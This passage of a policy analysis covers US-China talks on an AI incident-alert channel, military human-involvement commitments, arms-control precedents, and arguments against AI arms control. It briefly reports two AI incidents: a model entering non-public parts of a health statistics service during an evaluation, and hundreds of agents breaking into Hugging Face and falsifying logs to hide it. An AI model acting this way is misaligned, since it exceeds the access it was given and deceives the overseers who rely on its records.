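In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told Fox News afterwards that both leaders wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work on sensible rules together, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. The next day, Trump announced "joint guardrails" at the White House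 and worried that super intelligence "may be too super", but he didn't say what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### The incident channel

The channel would let either government quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving one of its AI models. As of mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would count, or how a government should respond to an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The White House hadn't given a start date either, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

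Analysts describe different thresholds for an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an alert could follow whenever an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

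In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. The same incident on a Chinese government website would meet Triolo's threshold for an alert but probably not Chan's.

Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes, that the United States and China lack shared criteria for alerting each other and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Without an alert, he argued, Chinese officials who traced an intrusion to American servers would have difficulty telling a company's failed experiment from an attack by the US government.

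A government can also share only the incidents it knows about. Triolo thinks each country would first have to require its main AI companies to report serious incidents to its own government, and the companies may not learn of them quickly. VOA describes another case in which nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done.

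An honest alert might also reveal what a country's best models can do, so both governments have a reason to delay alerts or leave out details. Triolo says that whether the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

### The dialogue due in November

The governments left most of these questions for their next session. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports that negotiators were short of time in September. It proposes that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report one.

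Bessent had a somewhat different agenda. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier mentioned two possible topics: uncontrollable AI agents, and AI helping terrorists or other non-state groups with cyber and biological weapons (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). China's public summary mentioned only "risks and benefits".

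The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. His proposal could slow both countries down if they made the requirements binding, but exchanging test methods would not delay any models.

On 21 November UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November. It is unclear whether the session took place or produced anything.

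Bessent and He lead the AI dialogue as well as the trade talks, and officials prepared the November session within the trade framework. This gives the dialogue political weight but also makes it easier for the talks to turn into bargaining over chips, as China had wanted in Geneva. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University recommended in May that the governments discuss chip exports at separate meetings. The Carnegie Endowment still opposes exchanging chips for safety commitments, though it acknowledges that China has invested more in AI safety since 2024. The Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for extreme risks.

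### Human involvement in military decisions

Bessent announced the military understanding on CNBC on 20 November and described it in two different ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

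The second version is much weaker. Suppose an officer orders an attack by 80 drones, which then choose their own targets. The second version would allow this because a human launched the operation, while the first might require a person to approve each strike. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the US administration hasn't explained which version it means. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding.

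VOA reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned the understanding. Xi's public call for human control of AI is consistent with it, but China's readout contained no specific limits on military systems. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but his account alone does not establish what Xi accepted, because the White House had also reported an agreement on the term "super intelligence" that Beijing never confirmed.

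Even under the stricter version, an officer involved in the decision might have only ten seconds to approve a target, which may be too little time to check it. The Chinese military wants software that speeds up commanders' decisions, and the Pentagon is developing AI agents to help manage battles. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

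### Rivals in an arms race also make agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet nuclear stockpile then grew roughly tenfold, to about 40,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. The hotline was meant to prevent a war neither government wanted, and it did not limit how many weapons either could build.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. This is a close precedent for the AI channel, although a possible nuclear detonation is a much clearer trigger than a "serious incident". The next year they froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, but both then fitted more warheads to each missile. So the United States and China could hold talks, and even agree to some limits,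 and still be in an arms race.

Agreements can also end part of an arms race. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to allow inspections. They had destroyed more than 2,600 missiles by the time the United States left the treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it.

### The case against AI arms control

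*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China would gain from a treaty in two ways. First, American courts would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would let its own companies cheat. Second, China is behind, so a rule that slowed everyone would help it catch up. Trump gave much the same reason in September for refusing to slow AI development.

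They also think inspectors couldn't verify a treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but an AI model can switch from writing a legal brief to writing a fraudulent email without any visible physical change. They would rather the United States deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access without seeking China's consent.

Their historical evidence is mixed. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, but acknowledge that other countries knew about these and lacked the will to respond. Better inspection wouldn't have fixed that failure of enforcement. They also cite the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance, but the 1987 treaty suggests that an agreement with an untrustworthy rival can still remove weapons for decades.

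Dodge and Hochberg's point about verification is strong against a ban on particular uses of AI, but weaker against a cap on the size of data centres, which Epoch AI already estimates from satellite images. Their own policy also requires officials to track chips, and they concede that chips already reach China through smuggling and cloud services. If the United States can't find enough of the chips to verify a treaty, it will also struggle to enforce export controls.

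None of this is a strong argument against an incident channel, because a government that cheated by staying silent would gain little military advantage and leave its rival no worse informed than before. Chris McGuire, who wants strict chip controls, accepts that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. But he thinks the September results may be close to the most the two governments can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

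### No limit on what either country builds

The incident channel would operate only after something had gone wrong. The dialogue commits the governments to exchange views, and the military understanding concerns how they use AI systems. None of the three would stop a company from training a larger model or an army from buying more drones. That month, only the American rule on rented chips restricted what either country could build, and it did so by denying China access to chips rather than by limiting the United States' own development.

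Trump's position changed between September and November, from refusing to slow down to promising joint guardrails. KJZZ noted that he made the promise while under pressure over technology outages at home. In Shenzhen the same week, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He could reject global rules and still accept some with China without contradicting himself, but Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role. He and Xi could put something in writing when they meet in Miami in December.

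Nuclear weapons are much easier to count than AI models, but countries still find it hard to agree on limits. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met on the November trip and agreed only to continue discussing nuclear risks. UDN reported that Trump said on the flight home that it was very difficult for a country with 4,000 warheads to offer to give up half of them.

So far, the two governments have shown very little restraint that would count as evidence against an arms race. Binding safety tests that delayed both countries' best models, or a shared cap on the largest training runs, would be better evidence. Xi's support for safety rules is weak evidence of restraint because China is behind and would lose less than the United States if both slowed down.
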